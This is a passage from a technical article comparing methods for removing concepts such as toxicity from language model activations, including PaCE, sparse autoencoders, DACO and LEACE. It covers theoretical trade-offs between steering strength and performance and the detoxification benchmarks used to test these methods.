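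A concept can point in a different direction at each layer, so each edited layer has its own dictionary. In the experiments, PaCE edited 19 layers (the 4th to the 22nd in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model) and used the 10,000 most frequent concepts. Activations in this Llama 2 model have 4,096 dimensions, so each dictionary has more than twice as many entries as dimensions.

GPT-4 then sorts the concepts for the task, using instructions and four examples, and scores how relevant each one is. For detoxification, it classifies "harmful" as undesirable and "bird" and "laptop" as benign. PaCE removes the 50 undesirable concepts with the highest scores. A new task requires sorting the concepts again, but no training or new scenarios.

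This works best if the word names what should be removed, which is less clear for faithfulness than for toxicity. The scenarios for "fabrication" describe people who fake a diploma or invent an excuse for missing work. They define fabrication as a topic, which a model may represent quite differently from its own uncertainty about a date.

When a user enters a prompt, PaCE looks for a few concepts that together reproduce the activation. This is sparse coding. With the concept vectors as the columns of a matrix $D$, it finds the coefficients $c$ that minimise

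$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert h - Dc\rVert^2 + \alpha\left(\tau\sum_i |c_i| + \frac{1-\tau}{2}\sum_i c_i^2\right)$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The first term measures how much of the activation the concepts fail to explain. The sum of absolute values, called an L1 penalty, sets most coefficients to exactly 0, because a concept that barely reduces the error costs more than it saves. The sum of squares, called a ridge penalty, discourages large coefficients and tends to divide the weight among similar concepts. Together they form the elastic net.

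The selected concepts never account for the whole activation. What remains is the residual, $r = h - Dc$, which may carry information such as grammar that no word in the dictionary covers. PaCE sets the coefficients of the unwanted concepts to 0, adds up the other concepts and puts the residual back. Everything except the unwanted terms cancels out, so the edit amounts to

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in U} c_i v_i$$

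where $U$ is the set of unwanted concepts. PaCE is therefore vector subtraction along up to 50 directions, with a separate strength for each that depends on the text.

If the dictionary contains only red and apple and there is no penalty, (1.6, 0.8) decomposes into 1 red + 1 apple. Deleting red leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly apple, and the same holds for the other two rows of the table. With PaCE's penalties, the coefficient of red in the "red apple" activation is about 0.97, so about 3% of red remains. Apple also has a component of 0.6 along the red direction, so a simple test for red along that direction would still give a positive reading after the edit, whereas it would give 0 after projection.

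PaCE also adapts less than its equation implies, because it decomposes the activation only once per prompt, just before the model generates its first token, and reuses those coefficients for the rest of the answer. If an answer starts politely and turns abusive halfway through, the edit strengths are still the ones computed at the start.

### When a larger dictionary hides the concept

With two entries in two dimensions, there is only one way to write each activation as a combination of dictionary entries, but with 10,000 entries in 4,096 dimensions there are infinitely many, and the penalties determine which one is used.

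Suppose the dictionary gains a third entry, cherry, which is approximately the unit vector (0.894, 0.447). The "red apple" activation, (1.6, 0.8), can now be written either as red plus apple or as about 1.79 times cherry. The L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2 for red plus apple but only 1.79 for cherry alone, so red and apple both get a coefficient of 0. Deleting red then leaves the activation unchanged, so it is still as red as before.

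PaCE's own settings give the same outcome in this example. A very small ridge penalty on its own would spread the activation over all three entries, with weights of about 0.62 for red, 0.62 for apple and 0.69 for cherry. Deleting the red entry would then remove only 62% of red. Red would be removed completely only if the list of unwanted concepts also included cherry, or if the dictionary had never contained cherry.

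Luo and colleagues describe the same effect as an advantage. They argue that in a sentence about killing time, sparse coding should choose "spend" and "time" over "kill", so deleting "kill" would leave the harmless sentence alone. This is plausible, but they present it as an argument, not a test result. The preference for few concepts protects the sentence when the entries chosen instead are harmless, but deletion misses the unwanted concept when one of those entries contains it.

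Removing 50 concepts reduces the risk, since the list is likely to include concepts closely related to the main target. Neighbouring entries in the dictionary tend to have similar meanings, and the closest entries to "love" include "affection" and "friendship". But GPT-4 judges each concept by its meaning, so it can miss an entry that, like "cherry", carries an unwanted concept without seeming unwanted itself.

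### Are the simpler methods special cases?

Luo and colleagues state that projection and subtraction are both special cases of their decomposition. This is correct for projection. If the dictionary contains only unwanted directions and there is no penalty, the best reconstruction of $h$ is its projection onto the space those directions span. Subtracting this reconstruction from $h$ gives the same result as orthogonal projection.

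The claim about subtraction doesn't hold. It concerns a dictionary with one entry $v$ of length 1 and a ridge penalty of weight $\lambda$. Minimising $\lVert h - cv\rVert^2 + \lambda c^2$ gives

$$c = \frac{h \cdot v}{1 + \lambda}$$

This coefficient depends on the activation, whereas subtraction uses the same strength for every text. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the coefficient of red in the "red apple" activation is 1.6 / 1.6 = 1, so the result matches subtraction at strength 1. For plain apple, the same $\lambda$ gives a coefficient of 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375, but subtraction at strength 1 removes 1.

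The proof shows that for any given activation and desired strength, some $\lambda$ produces that strength, but reproducing subtraction would require a single $\lambda$ that works for every activation. The ridge penalty instead produces partial projection, which removes the same fraction of each activation's component along the direction. This doesn't affect how PaCE works, but PaCE's advantage over subtraction can't come from being a more general version of it. Unlike subtraction, PaCE uses a strength that depends on the text.

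### Learning the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from activations, so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them 0, and the decoder turns those values back into an activation:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The function $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2$ and makes $z$ sparse, either by adding an L1 penalty on $z$ or by keeping only the largest few feature values. Each column of $W_d$ is the concept vector for one feature.

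To remove a concept, a developer sets its feature to 0. Setting it to a high value instead injects the concept, and researchers call either operation clamping. The simplest way to finish the edit is to decode the changed values $z'$, but this also throws away everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a form that adds the error back:

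$$h' = h + W_d(z' - z)$$

For the red apple, an encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) for red and (0, 1.25) for apple gives each feature a value of 1. If the activation also has a third entry of 0.3 that neither feature covers, it becomes (1.6, 0.8, 0.3). Setting red to 0 and decoding gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which loses the third entry. Adding the error back restores it, giving (0.6, 0.8, 0.3).

In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) edit one layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a publicly available SAE. They run pairs of prompts through the model and look for features that are active only on the wanted side or only on the unwanted side. They set the unwanted features to 0 and add a multiple of the average value to the wanted ones. Then they decode the result without restoring the SAE's error, as some other methods do.

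The text contained 0.95 grammar errors per hundred tokens with this edit, 1.18 with Contrastive Activation Addition and 0.78 with no edit. Reconstruction error could account for some of the increase from 0.78 to 0.95, and decoding with no feature changed would show how much. The edit strengthens wanted features as well as removing unwanted ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removal.

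An SAE encodes an activation with one matrix multiplication, whereas PaCE solves a new optimisation problem for each activation. The SAE can be less accurate, because a single encoder that serves all activations can miss the best sparse code for a particular one. The number of active features also matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment with 128 known directions, in which an SAE that kept 20 features per activation recovered 98.4% of the directions and one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%.

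Learned features also have no names, so someone has to read the texts that activate a feature and propose a description. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat that description as a hypothesis to test on new examples. Automatic interpretability scores are a weak check, because in several comparisons features from language models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones.

Each entry in PaCE's dictionary has a name from the start, but the model may not use the named concept as a unit. The dictionary is also limited to single words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) take a related approach in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space, and they write these vectors as sparse combinations of meaningful concepts to make them easier to interpret.

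In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a broad concept may split into several features, so clamping one leaves the others active. A specialised feature can also absorb a more general one. For example, if the cherry feature already implies red, the red feature may stay at 0 whenever the cherry feature is active. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that its concept is absent. Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs steer a model compared with a single direction.

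### DACO: a learned dictionary with names

*DACO* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines named concepts with an SAE to stop harmful answers from multimodal models, which process images as well as text.

DACO takes its 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For each concept, it retrieves the 50 best-matching image-caption pairs from a public collection, using CLIP to measure how closely both the image and the caption match the concept. It draws another 50 pairs from the worst-matching quarter of the collection. The concept's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, whereas PaCE used PCA to find the direction.

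These directions supply the starting values for the SAE's decoder, and training then adjusts them to fit real activations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's vision-language model, the SAE has 14,336 features, slightly fewer than the number of concepts. At one layer, starting from these directions raised the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduced from 85.6% to 89.3%. More than a tenth was still missing, so discarding the error can do harm.

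Features can move away from their original concepts during training, so DACO labels them again afterwards. A stronger model rates every concept as desirable or undesirable. DACO averages the directions of the top-rated concepts in each group and labels a feature undesirable if it lies close enough to the undesirable average, with the same rule for desirable ones. The edit is then

$$h' = h + \sum_i \delta_i d_i, \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases} -z_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is undesirable}\\ \gamma & \text{if it is desirable}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

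where $d_i$ is the feature's vector and $\gamma = 0.7$. The undesirable terms cancel exactly what the SAE found, and everything the SAE missed stays in place.

The desirable terms instead add the same amount of every desirable feature, whatever the text contains, which is concept injection with a fixed strength. DACO's safety results therefore can't show how well removal works on its own. Luo, Yang and colleagues also found that raising $\gamma$ made answers safer but lowered scores on a test of general ability with images.

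Labelling each feature with its nearest concept can produce wrong labels, because every feature has a nearest concept even if it represents something else. For one hacking request, the labels of the nine most active features included "computer system", "violence" and "aggressiveness", which fit the request well, but also "promptness", "number" and "copy".

### Why projection came out slowest

All these edits take time whenever the model writes. Luo and colleagues measured the average number of seconds per token for two Llama 2 chat models:

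| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| Vector subtraction | 0.062 | 0.109 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.514 | 0.780 |
| PaCE | 0.119 | 0.149 |

In the smaller model, projection was more than four times as slow as PaCE and more than twelve times as slow as no edit. These figures are strange because projection differs from subtraction only by a dot product. For one direction, it needs about 8,200 multiplications per layer, or about 156,000 over 19 layers. The model itself performs about 7 billion per token, roughly 45,000 times as many.

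The slowdown is probably due to an inefficient implementation. Even multiplying each activation by a full 4,096 by 4,096 projection matrix, which is far more work than necessary, would add less than 5% to the model's multiplications. A slowdown this large suggests another cause, such as rebuilding the matrix for every token or moving data between the processor and the graphics card. This can't be checked in the public repository of Luo and colleagues, which in a June 2025 snapshot contained the concept data and a script for reading it, but no code for the edits or the timings.

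Luo and colleagues report that one elastic-net decomposition takes 0.411 seconds, more than three times PaCE's total time per token. PaCE's average can be this low only because it decomposes once per prompt and spreads that time over the answer. Its answers took 44.8 seconds on average, which corresponds to about 376 tokens. If 0.411 seconds is the time for a single layer, 19 layers take 7.8 seconds. That adds 0.02 seconds per token to an answer of average length, but would add 0.39 seconds per token to a 20-token answer.

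The DACO study gives a better idea of how much sparse coding slows generation, although it doesn't time projection. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, vector addition increased the time per token by 10.8%, a PaCE-style decomposition by 49.4% and DACO by 14.6%. The elastic-net solver took 0.077 seconds per token and the SAE's encoder 0.0017. All three methods edited only the first 50 tokens of each answer. Vector addition still took about 0.02 seconds per token, about the same as subtraction in the PaCE study. The arithmetic is trivial, so most of that time is probably software overhead.

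Projection needn't slow the model down. If $v$ has length 1, projecting it out means multiplying the activation by the fixed matrix $I - vv^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A developer can apply this matrix once to the token vectors and to every weight matrix whose output goes into the activation, and store the results. The activation then has no component along $v$. A fixed subtraction can likewise be stored as a constant. PaCE and SAEs don't allow this shortcut, because the amount to remove has to be computed for each text.

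## What theory predicts about the cost of removal

All the methods described so far change a model's activations, either directly or through its weights. Theorists have tried to predict how quickly the unwanted concept and the model's other abilities each weaken as this change grows. Most of their results concern a fixed direction, so applying them to dictionaries takes some care.

### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

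*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model in which a developer adds a vector of length 1, multiplied by the edit strength $r$, to the activation at each of several layers. Adding a "harmless" vector is the same as subtracting the opposite "harmful" one, so the analysis covers both removal and injection.

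Their behaviour score $B$ is the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one. A score of −0.5, for example, means 25% acceptable and 75% unacceptable. If $B_0$ is the score before editing, the first theorem is

$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda\, r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\big)$$

tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, and arctanh is its inverse. $\lambda$ is the distance the activation after the last layer moves per unit of edit strength. $\Delta$ is the margin, the smallest amount by which one unit of that movement favours any acceptable answer over any unacceptable one.

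The second theorem concerns a question unrelated to the concept, which the unedited model answers correctly with probability $P_0$:

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\epsilon)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2 r^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the edit's random effects on the possible answers, and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the question. The theorem covers only the $T$ most likely tokens, and $\epsilon$ is the total probability of all the others. $\alpha$ measures how evenly the wrong answers split between those that gain on the correct answer and those that lose ground to it.

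The table uses $B_0 = -0.5$ and $P_0 = 0.9$, and sets the other constants to their simplest values ($\Delta\lambda = \lambda\sigma\beta = \alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$).

| Edit strength | Behaviour score, at least | Probability of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Increasing the edit strength from 0 to 0.5 raises the score by 0.45 and lowers the model's performance by 0.01. Increasing it from 1 to 2 raises the score by about as much but lowers performance by 0.11. If this is right, a strong edit harms performance more than a weak one relative to the gain in score.

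The loss grows slowly at first because the edit's random effects on different answers partly cancel. Suppose the two wrong answers to a question have probabilities of 0.05 each, and the edit multiplies the odds of one against the correct answer by $e^x$ and the odds of the other by $e^{-x}$. Their combined weight grows from 0.05 × 2 to $0.05\,(e^x + e^{-x})$, which is about $0.05\,(2 + x^2)$ for small $x$ because the terms in $x$ cancel.

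### Where the assumptions matter

Both theorems assume that the activation after the last layer moves in proportion to the edit strength. The first also assumes that this movement separates all acceptable answers from all unacceptable ones. Wolf and colleagues prove a version that allows some answers to fall on the wrong side if they are improbable, but it holds only up to a maximum edit strength, beyond which those answers could dominate the output.

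The second theorem depends on the pushes being random. In tests on Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters, the pushes on the ten most likely tokens looked roughly like random noise, and their spread grew in proportion to the edit strength. But the tests used exam questions on subjects such as medical genetics. The pushes may be less random for a question about the history of racial slurs, which is much closer to the concept that a detoxifying edit removes.

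If such an edit multiplied the odds of each wrong answer in the example, relative to the correct one, by the same factor $e^x$, the two changes would not offset each other. The probability of a correct answer would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 at $x$ = 0.5, 0.77 at $x$ = 1 and 0.55 at $x$ = 2. The overlaps between concept directions that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured suggest that this effect could be common for related subjects.

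The constants are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. The first theorem is written with $\Delta\lambda$, but its proof gives $\Delta\lambda/2$. The proof is right, because with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer exactly $\Delta$ apart, the score follows the curve with $\Delta\lambda/2$. Each score in the table therefore requires twice the edit strength listed, and reaching 0.90 requires a strength of 4.

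The second theorem gives only a loose upper bound. The proof defines $\alpha$ so that it can't exceed 0.5. At 0.5, the bound starts at 0.95 and falls below the original 0.90 only when the edit strength exceeds 1.4, so the theorem doesn't rule out a small edit that does no damage. (The table's $\alpha$ of 1 is still valid when the wrong answers are evenly balanced, as in the example.) The bound also holds only with probability $1 - 2/T$, which is 80% for ten candidate tokens and 50% for a question with four options.

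### The experimental check

Wolf and colleagues tested removal by steering the base version of Llama 2 13B towards "harmless" and "not racist", and injection by steering the chat version towards "harmful" and "racist". They used 128 pairs of texts and PCA to find each set of vectors, then scored answers to 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements at each edit strength.

All four scores rose along roughly S-shaped curves, and an edit strength of 2.5 was enough to turn each from negative to positive. With the same vectors, the probability of a correct answer on three MMLU subjects peaked at an edit strength near zero and fell on both sides, though the drop was still moderate at 2.5. The chat model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near zero strength, but that test covered only injection.

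This supports the general picture more than the formulas. Wolf and colleagues got values of $\Delta\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3 when they fitted it to the behaviour curves, but only 0.1 to 0.4 when they estimated it from the activations. Correcting the factor of two would raise the fitted values to between 1 and 6 and widen the gap. The gap doesn't contradict the theorem, because a lower bound can be well below the real curve, but it does mean that a developer can't use the theorem to choose a strength.

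The test on harmful instructions is also indirect. The model always picked its most likely token, so its answer to each instruction flipped from compliance to refusal at some strength. The average refusal rate rose gradually because the answers to different instructions flipped at different strengths.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives similar curves in a different way, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and is edited by adding a multiple of the difference of means. The probability of the target concept follows a tanh-shaped curve. For small edits, the average loss on the training data, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises with the square of the edit strength. The coefficient is half the variance in how strongly the edit pushes each possible next token, so an edit that pushed every token equally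 would not raise the loss.

This result is stronger than an upper limit, because in their theoretical model any edit that pushes tokens unequally increases the loss. For removal, though, part of that increase is intended, because a model that has stopped producing abuse will be worse at predicting any abusive passages in the data.

In real models the final activation also passes through a normalisation step that limits its length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output of a heavily edited model therefore stops depending on the prompt, and the loss levels off. They observed the local U-shape and the plateau in eleven language models. The plateau also undermines Wolf and colleagues' claim that a strong enough edit guarantees acceptable answers. Their guarantee requires the final activation to keep moving in proportion to the edit strength, which normalisation prevents.

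### One formula for weights and activations

Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do less damage than a single large push, since it makes many small changes, but they leave this to future work. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compare the two directly. A linear layer computes $Wh + b$ from its input $h$, and they write each method as a change to the weights $W$ or the constant $b$:

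$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both $W$ and $b$. LoRA changes only $W$, through the product $BA$, and vector addition changes only $b$. The multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ adjust the strength of a fine-tuning edit, so fine-tuning can have a trade-off curve like any other method. Orthogonal projection also fits the formula.

To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues take a prompt with two matched answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities that the model gives to these answers. Then

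$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{p_+}{p_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{p_+ + p_-}{1 - p_+ - p_-}$$

Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.06 and 0.02 to 0.03 and 0.001. Preference rises from 1.10 to 3.40, while utility falls from −2.44 to −3.44. The first answer becomes more likely relative to the second, but the model is less likely to give either.

This measure of utility counts a third answer from the edited model as a loss, even if it is just as good. The split into preference and utility also assumes that the two are independent, which is doubtful when concept directions overlap.

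Xu and colleagues explain the loss of utility with a hypothesis about the region of activation space that a model visits in training. The later layers have learned to read activations from that region. A small push stays close to it, but a large one produces activations that those layers read badly. They describe how readable the activations remain with a factor $D(m)$:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

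The decay factor $D(m)$ is 1 at $m_0$, where the line of edited activations crosses the region, and $L$ and $p$ set how fast it falls from there. Utility is a constant plus a multiple of $D(m)$. Preference is a constant plus $(a m + c)\,D(m)$, so it first rises with edit strength $m$ and then falls as $D(m)$ decays. With $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$, the factor is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at strengths of 1, 2 and 4. The product $m\,D(m)$ is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, so the strongest edit gains no more than the weakest. Near zero the decay is quadratic, which agrees with the other two theories.

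### How well the curves fit

Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, editing one layer in each. The tasks covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The final scores are higher when a concept is successfully added, although the curves also include negative multipliers, which push the model away from the concept.

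The curves for fine-tuned weights, LoRA and vectors had much the same shape. As edit strength increased, preference rose in a straight line, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero edit strength, and in some cases a slight edit raised it a little. The fitted formulas accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, including separate decay constants for positive and negative multipliers, and can therefore match many smooth shapes. Xu and colleagues also fitted the curves on training examples and used them to predict held-out ones, with mixed results. For vectors, the average $R^2$ for preference, where 1 is a perfect prediction, ranged from 0.53 to 0.88. For fine-tuned weights it ranged from 0.27 down to −3.79, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing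 the average. Most of the failures were on AxBench, which had only eight test examples per concept.

The fits also don't show that leaving the learned region causes the loss, because Xu and colleagues infer the decay from the curves and never measure how far an activation is from the region. Even when two methods' curves have similar shapes, one method can lose far more utility than the other for the same gain in preference.

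They also used the theory to design a training objective called SPLIT, which minimises

$$\lambda_+ L_+ + \lambda_- L_- + \gamma\,\max\big(0,\ \theta - (L_- - L_+)\big)$$

where $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the losses on the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The last pushes the preference, $L_- - L_+$, up to a target $\theta$ and then stops.

The table shows the combined AxBench score, out of 2, for concept, instruction following and fluency. It compares SPLIT with the best of the other objectives, which was usually RePS, an earlier method that also trains on preferences.

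| What was trained | Gemma, best other | Gemma, SPLIT | Qwen, best other | Qwen, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one layer | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Vector | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

SPLIT had the highest concept score in all six comparisons, but it clearly won only two on the combined score. The other differences in combined score are too small to mean much with 80 test examples. A plain difference of means scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, so training the vector helped much more than choosing between the better objectives.

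SPLIT would need some changes before it could be used for removal. If the negative answer is abusive, the term $\lambda_- L_-$ trains the model to keep abuse probable. A developer could lower $\lambda_-$, but that weakens the protection of utility the objective is meant to provide.

### The smallest edit that hides a concept

The goal in concept erasure theory is to find the smallest edit to a model's activations that removes a concept to a specified degree. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, requires that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations with a lower loss than a constant guess. Its central theorem shows that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

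Projecting out the difference of means already meets that condition, and so do many other edits. LEACE is the one among all linear edits (with a constant term allowed) that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, it amounts to

$$h' = h - \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,u$$

where $u$ is the difference of means, $\mu$ is the average activation, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how the entries of the activation vary together. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that orthogonal projection is the same edit if the activations have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real activations don't, so projection usually changes more than it needs to.

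In the red apple example, LEACE can preserve more than projection, which turned apple into apple − 0.6 red. Suppose half of all texts contain red, and the amount of apple varies independently. LEACE then turns both "apple" and "red apple" into apple + 0.5 red. All of apple survives because LEACE uses the covariance matrix to identify the part of the variation along the red axis that comes from apples.

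The 0.5 red remains because LEACE sets the concept to its average level instead of zero. A classifier can then no longer tell the texts apart, but this could be a problem for a model that writes text, since every activation would carry the average level of toxicity. The developer can subtract this constant level from every activation without weakening the guarantee.

### When the concept comes with useful information

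If apples appear in 80% of the red texts and 20% of the others, the difference of means becomes red + 0.6 apple. Apples now help predict red, so LEACE has to remove that information too. The apple value falls from 1 to 0.7 in a red text with an apple, rises from 1 to 1.3 in a text with an apple but no red, and falls from 0 to −0.3 in a red text without an apple. The correlation between apple and red is 0.6, so LEACE removes 36% (0.6²) of the variance in apple.

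*LEACE* shows that the harm from erasing a concept depends on the concept. Erasing part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between the entries of the activation vectors raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing tokens by their frequency alone. Grammar is an extreme case, since fluent text depends on it. Erasing gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, reduced accuracy at predicting a person's profession from a biography by only two percentage points, from 79.3% to 77.3%.

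*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* adds a requirement to LEACE: the covariance between the activations and some useful label must stay the same. This requirement cannot be met if the useful information lies entirely along the directions to be erased. It also makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained after the edit without a penalty on its weights, which makes the same predictions after any edit that deletes the same directions. It can help a language model, because the later layers stay frozen and depend on the information being where it was before the edit.

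*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a limit for any method, linear or not. If the edited activation contains no information about the concept, the information it keeps about the original is at most $H(X \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the activation $X$ that remains once the concept $A$ is known. With 1,024 equally likely activations, half of them toxic, the original carries 10 bits and the edited version at most 9. This loss looks small, but the theorem assumes a finite set of activations, each with or without the concept. It also treats all bits as equally valuable, and the bound isn't always attainable.

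LEACE guarantees much less than perfect erasure. Suppose texts with the concept sit at +1 or −1 on some axis in equal numbers, and all other texts sit at 0. The two groups have equal averages, so the guarantee holds, yet checking whether the value differs from 0 finds the concept every time. The layers after the edit are nonlinear and could learn such a check. The averages can also be equal overall but differ within each topic, in one direction for some topics and the opposite direction for others, which is why *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each group of a task.

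### Applying the theories to dictionaries

Wolf and colleagues assume that every text gets an edit of the same strength. Clamping an SAE feature to a high value comes close to this, and Wolf and colleagues cite similar trends in Anthropic's experiments with SAE features on Claude 3 Sonnet. When unwanted terms are deleted instead, the strength of the edit depends on the text. If a genetics question contains no unwanted concept, the coefficients to delete are 0 and the activation doesn't change. With the constants in the first table, an edit of strength 1 on one question in ten would lower average accuracy by 0.004, compared with 0.04 for an edit on every question. The gain is also limited, because deletion stops once the coefficient reaches 0.

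The formula of Xu and colleagues doesn't quite fit either, because the terms in a decomposition change from text to text, and the edit is linear only among texts that use the same terms. Their hypothesis does give a reason to expect deletion to do little damage. Removing red from a red apple should give an activation close to that of an ordinary apple, which the later layers can already process, though no one has yet measured this.

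Both advantages depend on finding the right coefficients. Decomposition can do this better than projection through what *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls explaining away. When one concept accounts for a piece of evidence, that evidence counts less towards another concept.

The mathematical guarantees for this are demanding. A standard sufficient condition for recovering $k$ concepts exactly, by minimising the sum of absolute coefficients, is

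$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two entries in the dictionary. For red and apple, $c$ is 0.6, so the condition covers only one concept at a time. Recovering ten would need every pair to stay below about 0.053, which is unlikely in a dictionary that contains both "love" and "affection". Recovery often works beyond the guarantee, as it did for the red apple, but it can also fail when entries overlap heavily, as *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes and the cherry example showed.

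The classical theory usually assumes that concepts occur independently, but some, such as insults and anger, often appear together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that interference depends on which concepts appear together as well as on overlap. Even a correctly recovered feature may have no influence on the output, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that researchers don't routinely test each feature for this.

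Dictionary deletion also lacks LEACE's guarantee, though that may be an advantage for controlling what a model writes. In the example where apples are a clue to redness, a perfect decomposition would delete red and leave every apple intact, so a classifier could still use the apples to guess which texts had been red. LEACE prevents this by distorting the apples. Hiding a job applicant's gender requires LEACE's kind of erasure, but someone who wants a model to stop being abusive probably doesn't want it to lose every subject that tends to come up in abusive text.

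## Detoxification experiments by the methods' authors

Researchers who propose a way to remove concepts often test it on toxicity first. They choose the prompts, the rival methods and the settings, which gives their method an advantage. Most of these experiments only remove a concept, though a few also inject one.

### The two benchmarks

In the standard RealToxicityPrompts test, a model writes 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scores every continuation. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) defines the test's two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. GPT-2's probability of toxicity was 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 after harmless ones.

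These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If 2.6% of a model's continuations were toxic regardless of the prompt, 25 attempts per prompt would produce at least one toxic text for 48% of prompts. A Perspective score also reflects the classifier's confidence, so a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily more abusive than one that scores 0.5. Welbl and colleagues add that 20 tokens are often too few to judge, and that stopping there can cut a word short, as when "assume" is cut to its first three letters and becomes an insult.

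Several recent studies, including *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), use only the benchmark's most challenging prompts and report an average score from Detoxify, a free classifier. Their results aren't comparable with the probabilities reported in older studies.

SafeEdit tests how models answer harmful questions under attack. GPT-4 wrote the safe reference answers, and Wang and colleagues corrected those their classifier flagged as unsafe. The benchmark has 4,050 training cases, 2,700 validation cases and 1,350 test cases. It also includes ordinary instructions, to check that a detoxified model still responds to normal requests. Wang and colleagues designed it for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for knowledge editing.

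### Early methods and the language of minorities

The simplest way to detoxify a model by fine-tuning is to train it further on harmless text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) did this with the medium-sized GPT-2 and compared it with three methods that don't change the weights. PPLM, an early form of activation editing, repeatedly adjusts the activations so that a toxicity classifier rates them as less toxic. GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text. Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

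All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the model worse at harmless text, especially text by or about minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English before editing, and about 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest settings.

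Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They judged the continuations from every method except fine-tuning to be less fluent than the original model's. When the prompt was in African American English, the detoxified models tended to change the subject, and some of their continuations made no sense.

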